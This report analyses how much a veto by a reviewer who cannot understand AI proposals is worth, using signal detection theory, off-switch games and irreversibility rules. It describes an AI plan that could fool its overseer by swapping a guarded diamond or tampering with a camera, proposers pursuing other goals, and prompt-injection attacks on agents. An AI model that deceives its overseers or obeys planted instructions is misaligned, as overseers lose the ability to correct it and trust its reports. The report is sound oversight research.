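# How many errors a veto catches when the person holding it does not understand the proposal

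## What a veto without understanding is

A person holds a veto without understanding when they can refuse a proposal but cannot judge what it would do. Jurors come close to this position when two expert witnesses contradict each other about a chemical, as do lay members of a research ethics committee when a study depends on statistics they never learned. People who give long tasks to AI systems are increasingly in this position too, when the system works out a course of action and then stops to ask permission to continue. A person in this position can still go by outward signs, such as irreversibility, disagreement among advisors, or unusual haste. The veto's usefulness then depends on how many bad proposals those signs lead the person to stop and how many good ones the person also blocks.

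*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that guard a diamond. An AI system runs it because the owner does not know how to work all the actuators. The system searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and selects sequences whose predicted pictures look good to people. A person could follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated. Suppose the system proposes several hundred actuator movements, and the owner must approve or veto them. The predicted picture shows the diamond on its pedestal, but the owner would see the same picture whether the plan kept the diamond safe, swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera.

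More cameras might help, and a very attentive owner might notice something wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider both ideas but don't rely on them, because they want a method that works in the worst case and regard such safeguards as "at best an empirical contingency". That description is fair, but one can measure how well such safeguards work.

In this report, a *proposal* is an action that a better-informed person or system puts forward and that goes ahead unless someone refuses it. It is *flawed* if carrying it out would do more harm than good, and *sound* otherwise. A *lay reviewer* is someone who can refuse a proposal but cannot judge its content. A *warning sign* is a feature of a proposal that a lay reviewer can observe and may take as a reason to refuse.

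Reviewers already work from such features. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on interviews with software practitioners who use AI agents and a survey of 115 respondents. The practitioners understood mainly what they could observe directly, such as the agent's outputs and changes. They granted permissions based on scope, risk, familiarity and fit with the task, without fully assessing what the agent was about to do, even though they were judging tools in their own line of work.

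Not understanding how a proposal works is not enough to make someone a lay reviewer, because they may still be able to judge its result. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes how AI systems built an entire mobile application for him although he knew neither the programming language nor the architecture. He could still judge the result by trying each thing the application had to let a user do. The owner of the SmartVault cannot test the result this way, because the only evidence of it comes through a camera that the plan may have corrupted.

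### Three ways of not understanding

Reviewers fail to understand proposals for different reasons, and much of the published evidence concerns people who could have understood and did not.

Some people who hold a veto do not read the proposal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises older research on software permissions, which found that few users attend to or understand the screens that appear when they install a program, and that people accept consent dialogs without weighing them when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. These people need to pay attention, and the design of a warning makes a large difference to whether the warning works. An institution can easily overlook the problem because, as Lumbroso points out, a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy any rule that requires only approval or rejection.

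Other reviewers read carefully but lack background knowledge that someone, perhaps an AI system, could teach them. Christiano and colleagues discuss a scheme in which AI assistants speed up ordinary learning and experiment, so that a human operator comes to understand attacks on the vault that no untrained person would recognise.

Reviewers cannot understand some proposals in any time available to them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener granted that people may in principle eventually comprehend every part of a machine's behaviour. But he said they might not do so before the machine has finished its task, or even within any given number of generations. Christiano and colleagues add an argument about computing, using AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a future version that only predicts well might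 take much less computing than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, getting the explanation could take more computing than building the predictor did, and a developer with a fixed amount of computing would end up with predictions that nobody can follow.

Whether someone counts as a lay reviewer depends on how much time they have. Lumbroso notes that several coding agents ask a person to allow or deny a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system) when that person has no realistic way to assess its consequences in the time available. A programmer who could probably trace what the command does in an afternoon is a lay reviewer when given ten seconds. Even careful reading can fall short because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in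 the action itself. A harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence, and a reviewer who sees only that step can't discover this by reading it more closely.

A lay reviewer, in the strict sense, is someone who could not understand the proposal even after any feasible amount of reading or teaching. Evidence about inattentive or untaught people applies only indirectly to such a reviewer, and it can mislead in either direction. A study of users who click through permission screens may make lay review look worse than it is, because a conscientious lay reviewer at least looks for warning signs. It may also make lay review look better than it is, because a distracted user who knows the subject will pick up some content that a lay reviewer could not. The same caution applies to experiments in which people approve an AI agent's commands one after another.

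### The four outcomes

Every proposal is either flawed or sound, and the reviewer either refuses or approves it. The table shows how many of 1,000 proposals fall into each of the four combinations, using figures invented for illustration.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 30 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 50 |
| Sound | 190 (blocked in error) | 760 (rightly let through) | 950 |
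| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, p, is the share of proposals that are flawed, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The *catch rate*, h, is the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer refuses, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The *false rejection rate*, f, is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses, here 190 out of 950, or 20%.

The catch rate alone is not enough to judge a veto, because someone who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 100%. A better measure is the *likelihood ratio*, h/f, which is the catch rate divided by the false rejection rate. It is 3 in the table, and a ratio of 1 would mean that refusals carry no information. If the reviewer had refused 220 proposals at random, about 11 would have been flawed. Going by warning signs caught 19 more than that, but only about one refusal in seven was of a flawed proposal. Whether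 such a veto is worthwhile depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that deals with picking out signals from noise, separates two things that both affect these rates. Imagine that each proposal leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Flawed proposals arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination*, or d-prime, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to refuse. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard version, in which suspicion follows a bell curve in each group. If the two curves are equally wide, then

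d-prime = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For the reviewer in the table this gives 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. Now let the same reviewer become more nervous and refuse half of all sound proposals. Discrimination stays at 1.1, the catch rate rises to about 86%, and the reviewer stops 43 of the 50 flawed proposals while blocking 475 sound ones. The reviewer has become more cautious and no more perceptive.

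*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this distinction to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitoring as a search for cues, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in, and do badly if the cues are hidden or late. A lay reviewer's only cues are the warning signs, so the reviewer can tell flawed proposals from sound ones no better than those signs do, however hard they concentrate.

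Ordinary records seldom include all the numbers in the table. A log shows 220 refusals and 780 approvals, but not which of the refused proposals would have done harm, because they were never carried out. One way to find the catch rate is a *seeded test*, in which an examiner mixes proposals with known flaws in with ordinary ones and counts how many of the flawed ones the reviewer refuses.

### Why the question arises in AI safety

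AI agents can take wrong actions with serious or irreversible consequences. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing outputs does not reliably catch these errors, and nobody can test for all of them beforehand, because developers build agents to handle situations no one has listed. So people have to judge actions while the agent is running.

An overseer needs more than the authority to stop the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. A lay reviewer with a working veto has the causal power but not enough knowledge. Wiener compared this predicament to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles may be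 sound but he cannot stand because he cannot feel how his body is placed. Sterz and colleagues allow for imperfect knowledge, so long as the overseer knows enough to reduce the risk. Warning signs may therefore be enough in some settings, but this has to be measured.

Some designs for safe AI rely on a human to make the decision at difficult moments. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many theories of how its world works. It takes the most probable theories until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. That reward is the policy's pessimistic value. The agent also draws at random one theory of the world and one theory of how its human mentor behaves, and calculates the reward the mentor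 would achieve if both were true. If that reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the agent lets the mentor pick the action.

Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also proved a safety guarantee for any one event that has never happened and is of a kind the agent's theories can represent. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own initiative is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. Here w is the initial probability of one particular theory, which is identical to the truth except that all reward stops once the event occurs. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 for the guarantee to reach 99%.

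Both guarantees depend on how good the mentor is. An agent that matches a poor mentor may still perform poorly, and the safety result rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. That trust is easier to justify for a mentor than for a lay reviewer, because the mentor chooses an action instead of judging the agent's, and a cautious person can do that by sticking to familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge this difference when they discuss other designs, in which a human watches the agent and intervenes. They note that the human may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is so complex that the same human would never stumble into it. Their theorems do not cover a mentor who only approves the agent's plans.

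In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that AI systems should seek human approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. Pressing "Okay" should not count as approval unless the person understands the rationale, the drawbacks and the benefits. The AI would be responsible for ensuring that the person understands, and might have to teach the relevant background first and even set a quiz. He thought developers could start on this with the systems available at the time. He also warned that there would be pressure to drop the rule because it slows everything down, and that regulators might be pressured to use it to keep AI out of jobs it could do well.

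This is a good answer for a reviewer who only lacks teaching, provided the teaching is honest and improves judgement. Explanations don't always improve it. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. For proposals that nobody can teach in time, Schulman's rule, taken literally, means refusing them all. That catches every flawed proposal in the group but also rejects every sound one. To let any of the sound ones go ahead, people must be allowed to approve proposals they do not understand, which means relying on warning signs again.

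### What a refusal leaves in place

Refusing a proposal leaves things as they are, which is not always safe. Whether a proposal does more harm than good therefore depends on what would happen if the reviewer refused it. In the SmartVault, an order to seal every door for a week would do more harm than good on an ordinary night, but the same order may be sound if a thief is already inside.

Gaube and colleagues list harm from inaction as well as harm from mistaken intervention. One of their examples is an AI tool that looks for acute bleeding in head scans. If a clinician wrongly dismisses its finding, the patient goes on bleeding. A refusal can instead be a *referral*, which sends the proposal to a second, more competent check, but the patient has to wait for that check.

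## How good a veto must be to be worth having

A refusal can prevent harm or cause it, so the worth of a veto depends on what the refusals add up to over many proposals. Write L for the average loss that a reviewer averts by stopping a flawed proposal, and B for the average benefit that people lose when the reviewer stops a sound one, both in the same unit. A share p of the proposals is flawed and the reviewer refuses a share h of those, which saves p·L·h per proposal. The other 1 − p are sound, and refusing a share f of them costs (1 − p)·B·f. Compared with approving everything, then,

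net gain per proposal = p·L·h − (1 − p)·B·f,

which is above zero only if

h/f > (1 − p)·B / (p·L).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which depends on the reviewer. The right-hand side is a break-even ratio that depends only on the stakes and the base rate.

Suppose 1% of 1,000 proposals are flawed. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.5 and a false rejection rate of 0.1 stops 5 of the 10 flawed proposals and 99 of the 990 sound ones. The veto is therefore worth having only if L, the harm done by a flawed proposal, is more than 19.8 times B, the benefit of a sound one. The veto nearly halves the share of flawed proposals among those that go ahead, from 1% to about 0.56% (5 of 896), but it also rejects a tenth of the sound ones. If L is ten times B, the veto prevents 50B of harm and loses 99B of benefit.

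The same reviewer's veto is much more useful when errors are common. If 10% of proposals are flawed, the reviewer stops 50 flawed proposals and blocks 90 sound ones, so the veto is worth having when L is more than 1.8 times B.

Higher stakes strengthen the case for a mediocre veto only up to a point. In the 1% example, the reviewer approves 891 sound proposals and 5 flawed ones. If L is more than 178.2 times B, those approvals do more harm than good overall, and refusing everything would be better. So this veto is worth having only when L is between 19.8 and 178.2 times B. Above that range, the stakes are a reason not to take such actions while the reviewer is this poor at spotting flawed proposals.

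Referral changes these numbers a great deal, even though the lay reviewer is no better at spotting flaws, because a sound proposal sent for a second check loses some time instead of its whole benefit. Suppose each referral loses 0.05B in delay and expert hours, and the expert stops four of the five flawed proposals and releases all the sound ones. The 104 referrals then lose 5.2B and save 4L, so they are worthwhile once L exceeds 1.3B.

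### A veto that carries no information

If the reviewer refuses flawed and sound proposals at the same rate r, so that h = f = r, the net gain becomes

r · [p·L − (1 − p)·B].

The bracket does not depend on the reviewer. If it is negative, refusals lose on average, so the best choice is to approve everything (r = 0). If it is positive, the best choice is to refuse everything (r = 1). A reviewer who refuses only some proposals gets a fraction of the gain or loss from refusing them all, so an uninformative veto is never better than the better of those two fixed rules. At the 1% base rate, with L at 200 times B, refusing a tenth of proposals at random gains 101B per thousand proposals, while refusing them all gains 1,010B.

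*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about a robot that can ask a person for permission. The paper compares being switched off by a person whose answer is independent of the action's value to being struck by lightning. Asking such a person is worth some average of acting and switching off, so it can't be worth more than the better of the two.

Random refusals don't improve the proposals that come in, either, since a proposer gains nothing by bringing better ones.

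### Discrimination and threshold

A more nervous reviewer has a lower threshold for refusing, which raises both h and f, so each threshold gives a different pair of rates. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, plot all the pairs one decision-maker could reach, with f on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical. Engineers call this a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. It starts at the lower left, where the reviewer refuses nothing, and bends up to the upper right, where the reviewer refuses everything. The diagonal between those corners represents an uninformative veto, where h = f. A more discriminating reviewer has a curve that bows further above the diagonal, while a change of threshold only moves the reviewer along the same curve.

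The table gives some points on these curves for the standard model with two equally wide bell curves. Its second column gives the area under the curve, another measure that Swets and colleagues describe. This area equals the share of correct answers when someone sees a flawed and a sound proposal side by side and has to say which is flawed.

| d-prime | Correct choices from a pair | h when f = 0.05 | h when f = 0.20 |
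|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The reviewer in the worked example, with h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, has a d-prime of about 1.3. At a d-prime of 0.5, a reviewer who blocks one sound proposal in five still misses almost two-thirds of the flawed ones. At any d-prime in the table, the likelihood ratio is higher when the false rejection rate is lower. With a d-prime of 1, it is about 5.2 when f is 0.05 and 2.8 when f is 0.20. A reviewer who refuses only the most suspicious proposals has better grounds for each refusal but makes fewer refusals.

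The highest threshold is still not necessarily the best one. Suppose the reviewer lowers the threshold a little, so that h rises by a small amount Δh and f by Δf. The extra refusals bring a gain of p·L·Δh and a loss of (1 − p)·B·Δf. The reviewer should therefore keep lowering the threshold until Δh/Δf, the slope of the curve, has fallen to (1 − p)·B/(p·L). This is the same break-even ratio as before, but applied to the last refusal instead of to all of them together. A veto can be worth having overall even though its most marginal refusals do harm. Swets and colleagues point out that this slope is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often that exact amount of evidence occurs in bad cases than in good ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) derives the threshold from the values of the four outcomes in the same way, for people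 aided by an alarm system. When the alarm sounds, the threshold changes, because something is now more likely to be wrong.

With a base rate of 1%, L at 50 times B, and a reviewer whose d-prime is 1, the best threshold produces a false rejection rate (f) of about 0.12 and a catch rate of about 0.43. The veto then gains roughly 97B per thousand proposals. Thresholds that give f = 0.05 or f = 0.20 still gain 80B or more, so a moderate mistake about the threshold does little harm here. A perfect reviewer would gain 500B, and most of the shortfall comes from weak discrimination, which no threshold can correct.

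If L is only 10 times B, the same reviewer using the best threshold catches about 4% of flawed proposals and gains about 1B per thousand proposals. In theory the veto is still worth having, because under a bell curve some level of suspicion is always high enough to justify a refusal. But a lay reviewer with a handful of yes-or-no warning signs may never have strong enough evidence to refuse. If the most damning combination of signs is only five times as common among flawed proposals as among sound ones, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed five at any threshold.

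Instructions and incentives mostly change the threshold. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Removing such targets would make people refuse more often, but would not necessarily help them tell which outputs are bad. To see whether the threshold or the ability to spot bad outputs has changed, one needs to know how often people refuse bad outputs and how often they refuse good ones. Swets and colleagues describe a radiologist who goes from catching 80% of cancers with 20% false alarms to catching 95% with 50%. They leave the reader to judge whether the radiologist has become more accurate. Under the bell-curve model, d-prime is about 1.7 before and 1.6 after, so the change is almost entirely in how readily the radiologist says "cancer".

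### Why a single score misleads

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley forecast, district by district, whether there would be tornadoes in the United States. He correctly forecast 28 tornadoes, missed 23, gave 72 false alarms and correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times (reprinted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Rare and severe event forecast verification*). He was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that same year that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast "no tornado". His forecasts were still rather good, because he caught 55% of tornadoes with a false alarm rate of 2.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 21 and a d-prime of about 2.

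Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed tornado and a false alarm, and when the event is rare the false alarms dominate. The same is true of a veto. At a base rate of 1%, a rubber stamp that approves everything is 99% accurate, while the reviewer in the worked example is 89.6% accurate, even when L is a hundred times B and the veto is well worth having. Ebert and Milne argue for the Peirce skill score, h − f, which is 0.52 for Finley and zero for anyone who always makes the same forecast. It is a large improvement on accuracy, but it ranks vetoes by their net gain only if p·L equals (1 − p)·B. For other stakes, the net gain has to be calculated from h and f separately.

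An approval rate is even less informative. A reviewer refuses a share p·h + (1 − p)·f of all proposals, which depends almost entirely on f when flawed proposals are rare. If p is 1% and f is 10%, a reviewer who catches no flawed proposals refuses 9.9% of everything, and one who catches them all refuses 10.9%. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about how many errors an institution stops from a reported refusal rate of about 10%.

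In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with different kinds of AI help or none. The AI was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d-prime differed significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. This shift in threshold was largest, at 0.34 standard deviations, when the recommendation came with an explanation. For someone with a d-prime of 1, a shift of that size from the study's baseline would raise false alarms from about 5% to 9% and hits from about 25% to 37%. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no different. With only 20 trials per participant, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in accuracy, and it tested spotting themes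 rather than vetoing proposals. Still, anyone who redesigns an approval screen and checks only whether accuracy has held up could easily miss a similar change in threshold.

The largest set of measurements close to a veto comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets. People received AI advice on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the likelihood of rearrest, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When the advice contradicted a person's first judgement, people rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, but also in 66% of the cases where it was right. Their d-prime for telling wrong advice from right in these disagreements was only about 0.4.

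The cases where people disagree with the AI are a selected group, though, and a person's own first judgement already carries information. Berger and colleagues assume in their model that nobody drops an answer the AI agrees with. On that assumption, out of every 100 pieces of advice, people rejected about 10 of the 23 wrong ones and 14 of the 77 right ones. Their catch rate was therefore 45% and their false rejection rate 18%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and a d-prime of about 0.8. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the break-even ratio is 77/23, or 3.3, so on average these people would have done slightly better by always taking the advice.

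The average covers quite different situations. In one dataset, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time on their own, against 87% for the AI. They could have gained a lot by rejecting less advice. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive, and both they and the AI were right more than 80% of the time. Changing how readily they took advice would not have helped them much, and they would have needed to get better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations from the AI did not consistently make people better at this.

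Nearly all of these people could examine the case itself, and some were dermatologists. A lay reviewer can judge only by outward signs, so a d-prime of 0.8 is probably a high estimate for lay review of similar advice. It could be too low where the AI's mistakes are obvious, but few of the mistakes in these datasets were.

### When the proposer already knows what the reviewer knows

So far the proposer has only made proposals, but one that wants what the reviewer wants can also decide whether to seek approval. Two models of AI systems with an off switch give conditions under which it should.

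In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is considering one action but is uncertain how much a person would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows the action's value and allows it only if that value is not negative. The robot chooses the option with the highest expected value for the person. It never loses by waiting, because the person stops only bad actions, and it gains if the action could be either good or bad. If the action is worth B with probability 1 − p and −L with probability p, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by the smaller of p·L and (1 − p)·B. This person vetoes every bad action (h = 1) and no good ones (f = 0).

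The result weakens as the person becomes less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. They also analyse an adult who makes mistakes, but mostly when little is at stake. That reasonably describes someone who understands the options and is a bit careless. It fits a lay reviewer badly, because a disastrous proposal may look no more alarming to them than a trivial one.

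Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption about small stakes and let the person be wrong with any probability, which may differ for good and bad actions. They show that the robot's best choice then depends on just five numbers. In the notation used here these are p, L, B, h and f, and waiting is worth

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − h)·L.

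The last line of their proof gives this correctly, but the printed theorem has a wrong probability in one term. Subtracting the value of acting without asking, (1 − p)·B − p·L, leaves the net gain of the veto, p·L·h − (1 − p)·B·f. So a robot that shares the person's interests and estimates these five numbers correctly prefers asking to acting exactly when this gain is positive.

In both models, the person knows the value of the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the person and the AI have separate and incomplete observations of the world. In the main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The AI doesn't know that, but it knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. Code for the new version crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5,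 while code for the old version fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1. If the AI always asks, the two can average at most 1. If it runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, they average 1.75. The person's veto is valuable here because the person knows something the AI does not, and it is most valuable when the AI asks only about the dangerous code.

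A lay reviewer is usually in a weaker position. The AI can see that its own plan is irreversible or that the advisors disagree, and much else. Garber and colleagues call the person's observations redundant if they add no information about the state of the world to what the AI has already observed. In that case, by their Proposition 4.3, there is a best pair of strategies in which the AI never waits for approval. An AI that knows everything the person would go by can work out what the person would decide and do it directly. Waiting may be equally good, for instance if the person approves everything, but it cannot be better.

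The proof needs strong assumptions. The person and the AI share one payoff, and both play a best pair of strategies, which requires a rational person. They also agree on how likely the states of the world are, they meet only once, and asking does not reduce the payoff. If asking did reduce it, a lay veto would look worse. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the person cares about, so a strategy that maximises it may still be undesirable.

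Telling the reviewer more can improve results while making the AI consult them less often. If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person without loss, but this is impossible by definition with a lay reviewer. In a variant of the file-deletion example, the person at first knows only whether the system is version 1 or version 2, and the AI does best to ask every time. Once the person also knows which kind of version 1 it is, the pair's best average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the AI now asks about only one of the two types of code.

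### What is left when the proposer can be wrong

An AI can satisfy every assumption of the proposition and still make flawed proposals, because it does not know everything. A lay reviewer cannot reduce the harm from these errors without losing more good. Such an AI proposes something only if it expects more good than harm, given all it has seen, including any warning signs. Any group of its proposals selected by their warning signs alone will therefore also do more good than harm on average, and refusing the group would lose more than it saved, however many of the proposals were flawed.

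In the worked example, the reviewer refused 104 proposals, of which 5 were flawed. If L is 50 times B, carrying out all 104 would have done 250B of harm and 99B of good. A proposer with the right goals and sound judgement would have held back enough of them for the rest to do more good than harm. If it submitted them all, its goals or its judgement were at fault. It might have overlooked the warning sign, underestimated the harm, or pursued something other than the reviewer's interests.

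A lay veto can only be useful against faults of this sort, which break the assumption of optimal play or of a shared payoff, and only some of these faults make it useful. If an AI is overconfident about irreversible actions in particular, it will propose too many bad ones, which the reviewer can look for. Knowing that an action is irreversible may help the reviewer very little if the AI is just as overconfident about everything else.

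The numbers in the formula therefore have to describe the proposals that reach the reviewer after the proposer has screened them. A better proposer makes the veto harder to justify. If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the reviewer still has h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, L has to exceed B by a factor of about 200 instead of 20. Screening might well lower the catch rate too, since the errors most likely to survive it are the ones that look normal. An organisation can test whether the veto is worth having, without waiting for a disaster, by asking experts to assess a sample of the proposals that lay reviewers refused and judge whether, taken together, they would have done more harm than good.

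## Refusing because an action cannot be undone

A reviewer who understands nothing else about a proposal may still be able to find out whether anyone could undo it. Knowing this helps the reviewer judge how much harm a mistake would do, but not how likely a mistake is. Taken alone, then, irreversibility is a reason to lower the threshold for refusing, but it does not help the reviewer tell mistaken proposals from sound ones.

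Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are irreversible, and that 1% of both the irreversible and the reversible proposals are flawed. A reviewer who refuses everything irreversible stops 1 of the 10 flawed proposals and 99 of the 990 sound ones. The catch rate and the false rejection rate are both 10%, the same as expected from refusing a tenth of the proposals at random. The rule still does more good than harm if a flawed proposal does 200 times as much harm as a sound one does good, because the refusals prevent harm equal to the benefit of 200 sound proposals and give up the benefit of only 99.

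If L were 200B for every proposal, refusing everything would be better still. The rule makes sense when the stakes differ between the two groups. Suppose a flawed reversible proposal does only 10B of harm, because someone notices and repairs most of the damage. Refusing the 900 reversible proposals would then prevent 90B of harm but forgo 891B of benefit. The best policy is to refuse all the irreversible proposals and approve all the reversible ones, even though the reviewer cannot tell a flawed proposal from a sound one in either group.

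If L is 50B for irreversible proposals, refusing all of them would lose 99B to save 50B, so the reviewer needs evidence beyond irreversibility to justify a refusal. The break-even likelihood ratio for that evidence is about 2 for irreversible proposals and about 10 for reversible ones. A second warning sign that is three times as common among flawed proposals as among sound ones would therefore justify refusing an irreversible proposal but not a reversible one.

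AI agents show the same effect when they become more cautious without learning anything new. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents an irreversible action, such as cancelling a reservation, and a search tool that returned only the first matching record, so the agents could hardly tell whether one record matched or two. Zhao and colleagues prove that when two situations look exactly alike to an agent, any added check changes how often it acts without asking by the same amount in both. In the experiment, an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised made most agents act at least 20 percentage points less often when there was one record and no reason to hesitate. Every agent's rates of acting with one record and with two were still within 9 points of each other.

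### Whether irreversible proposals are flawed more often

If 3% of the irreversible proposals are flawed and the rate for reversible ones stays at 1%, there are 12 flawed proposals. Refusing everything irreversible catches 3 of them, or 25%, and blocks 97 of the 988 sound proposals, or 9.8%, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.5. The rule is now worthwhile once L exceeds about 32B, instead of 99B. If only 0.3% of the irreversible proposals were flawed, the ratio would be about 0.3, and a refusal under this rule would be more likely than a random refusal to block a sound proposal.

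In some tasks, the irreversible actions are almost exactly the errors. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) had a program choose random moves in a classic control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and vetoed every move that a trained estimator rated as too hard to reverse. The program then kept the pole up seemingly indefinitely, while two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. A falling pole is hard to bring back, and letting it fall counts as failure, so a veto based only on reversibility separates good moves from bad ones very well here.

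In customer service, by contrast, many legitimate requests cannot be cleanly undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a veto on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. Its program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse an action and refuses the action if it finds none that scores well enough. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of six AI models and three kinds of task. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program had often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request.

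The results are consistent with a veto being worth more when the proposer makes more mistakes, but they give little support to the idea that irreversibility identifies those mistakes. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues removed nearly all the information about how to reverse actions, so the program refused almost every change to the airline's data. The task score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The veto may have prevented harm that task scores don't measure directly, but the simpler explanation is that this model did better when it changed less.

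Deliberate attacks might be easier to catch. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort software tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They replayed recorded agent runs to see where a rule based on these classes would have paused to ask a person. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the data the agent read. The rule paused at all 29 attack actions they could identify and at 1,904 of 8,761 calls (22%) in harmless runs, a likelihood ratio of 4.6.

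But 11 of those 29 catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. Without that assumption, the rule caught 18 attacks, the same number as a crude rule based on whether a call reads or writes, and it paused almost as often. The remaining ratio of 2.9 may exist mainly because attacks usually have to change or send something, while most ordinary calls only read.

The number of errors the rule can catch also depends on how common irreversible proposals are. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified about a million calls that agents made to software tools and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. If irreversible calls are no more error-prone than others, refusing them all catches 0.8% of errors. The rule would catch half of all errors only if irreversible calls were flawed 124 times as often as the rest.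 It might still prevent much of the total harm if irreversible errors are far more harmful than others.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have another reason for caution about irreversible actions, even those with a positive expected benefit. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, identified this reason independently. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

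Suppose clearing a wood for a road brings a net gain of 2 this year. Next year the road will turn out to be worth either 10 more than the wood, with probability 0.6, or 10 less, with probability 0.4, so the expected gain next year is 2.

| Plan | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the wood now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then clear it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, learn which is worth more, then decide | 0 | 6 | 6 |
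| Clear now, if the wood could be restored free of charge | 2 | 6 | 8 |

In the third row, people clear the wood only if the road turns out to be worth more, so they gain 10 with probability 0.6 and lose nothing otherwise. Learning raises the value of waiting from 2 to 6, and the difference of 4 is the *quasi-option value*. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that this is the value of learning conditional on having preserved the wood. Clearing now is right only if this year's gain is more than 4, whereas any gain above zero would be enough if people had no chance to learn.

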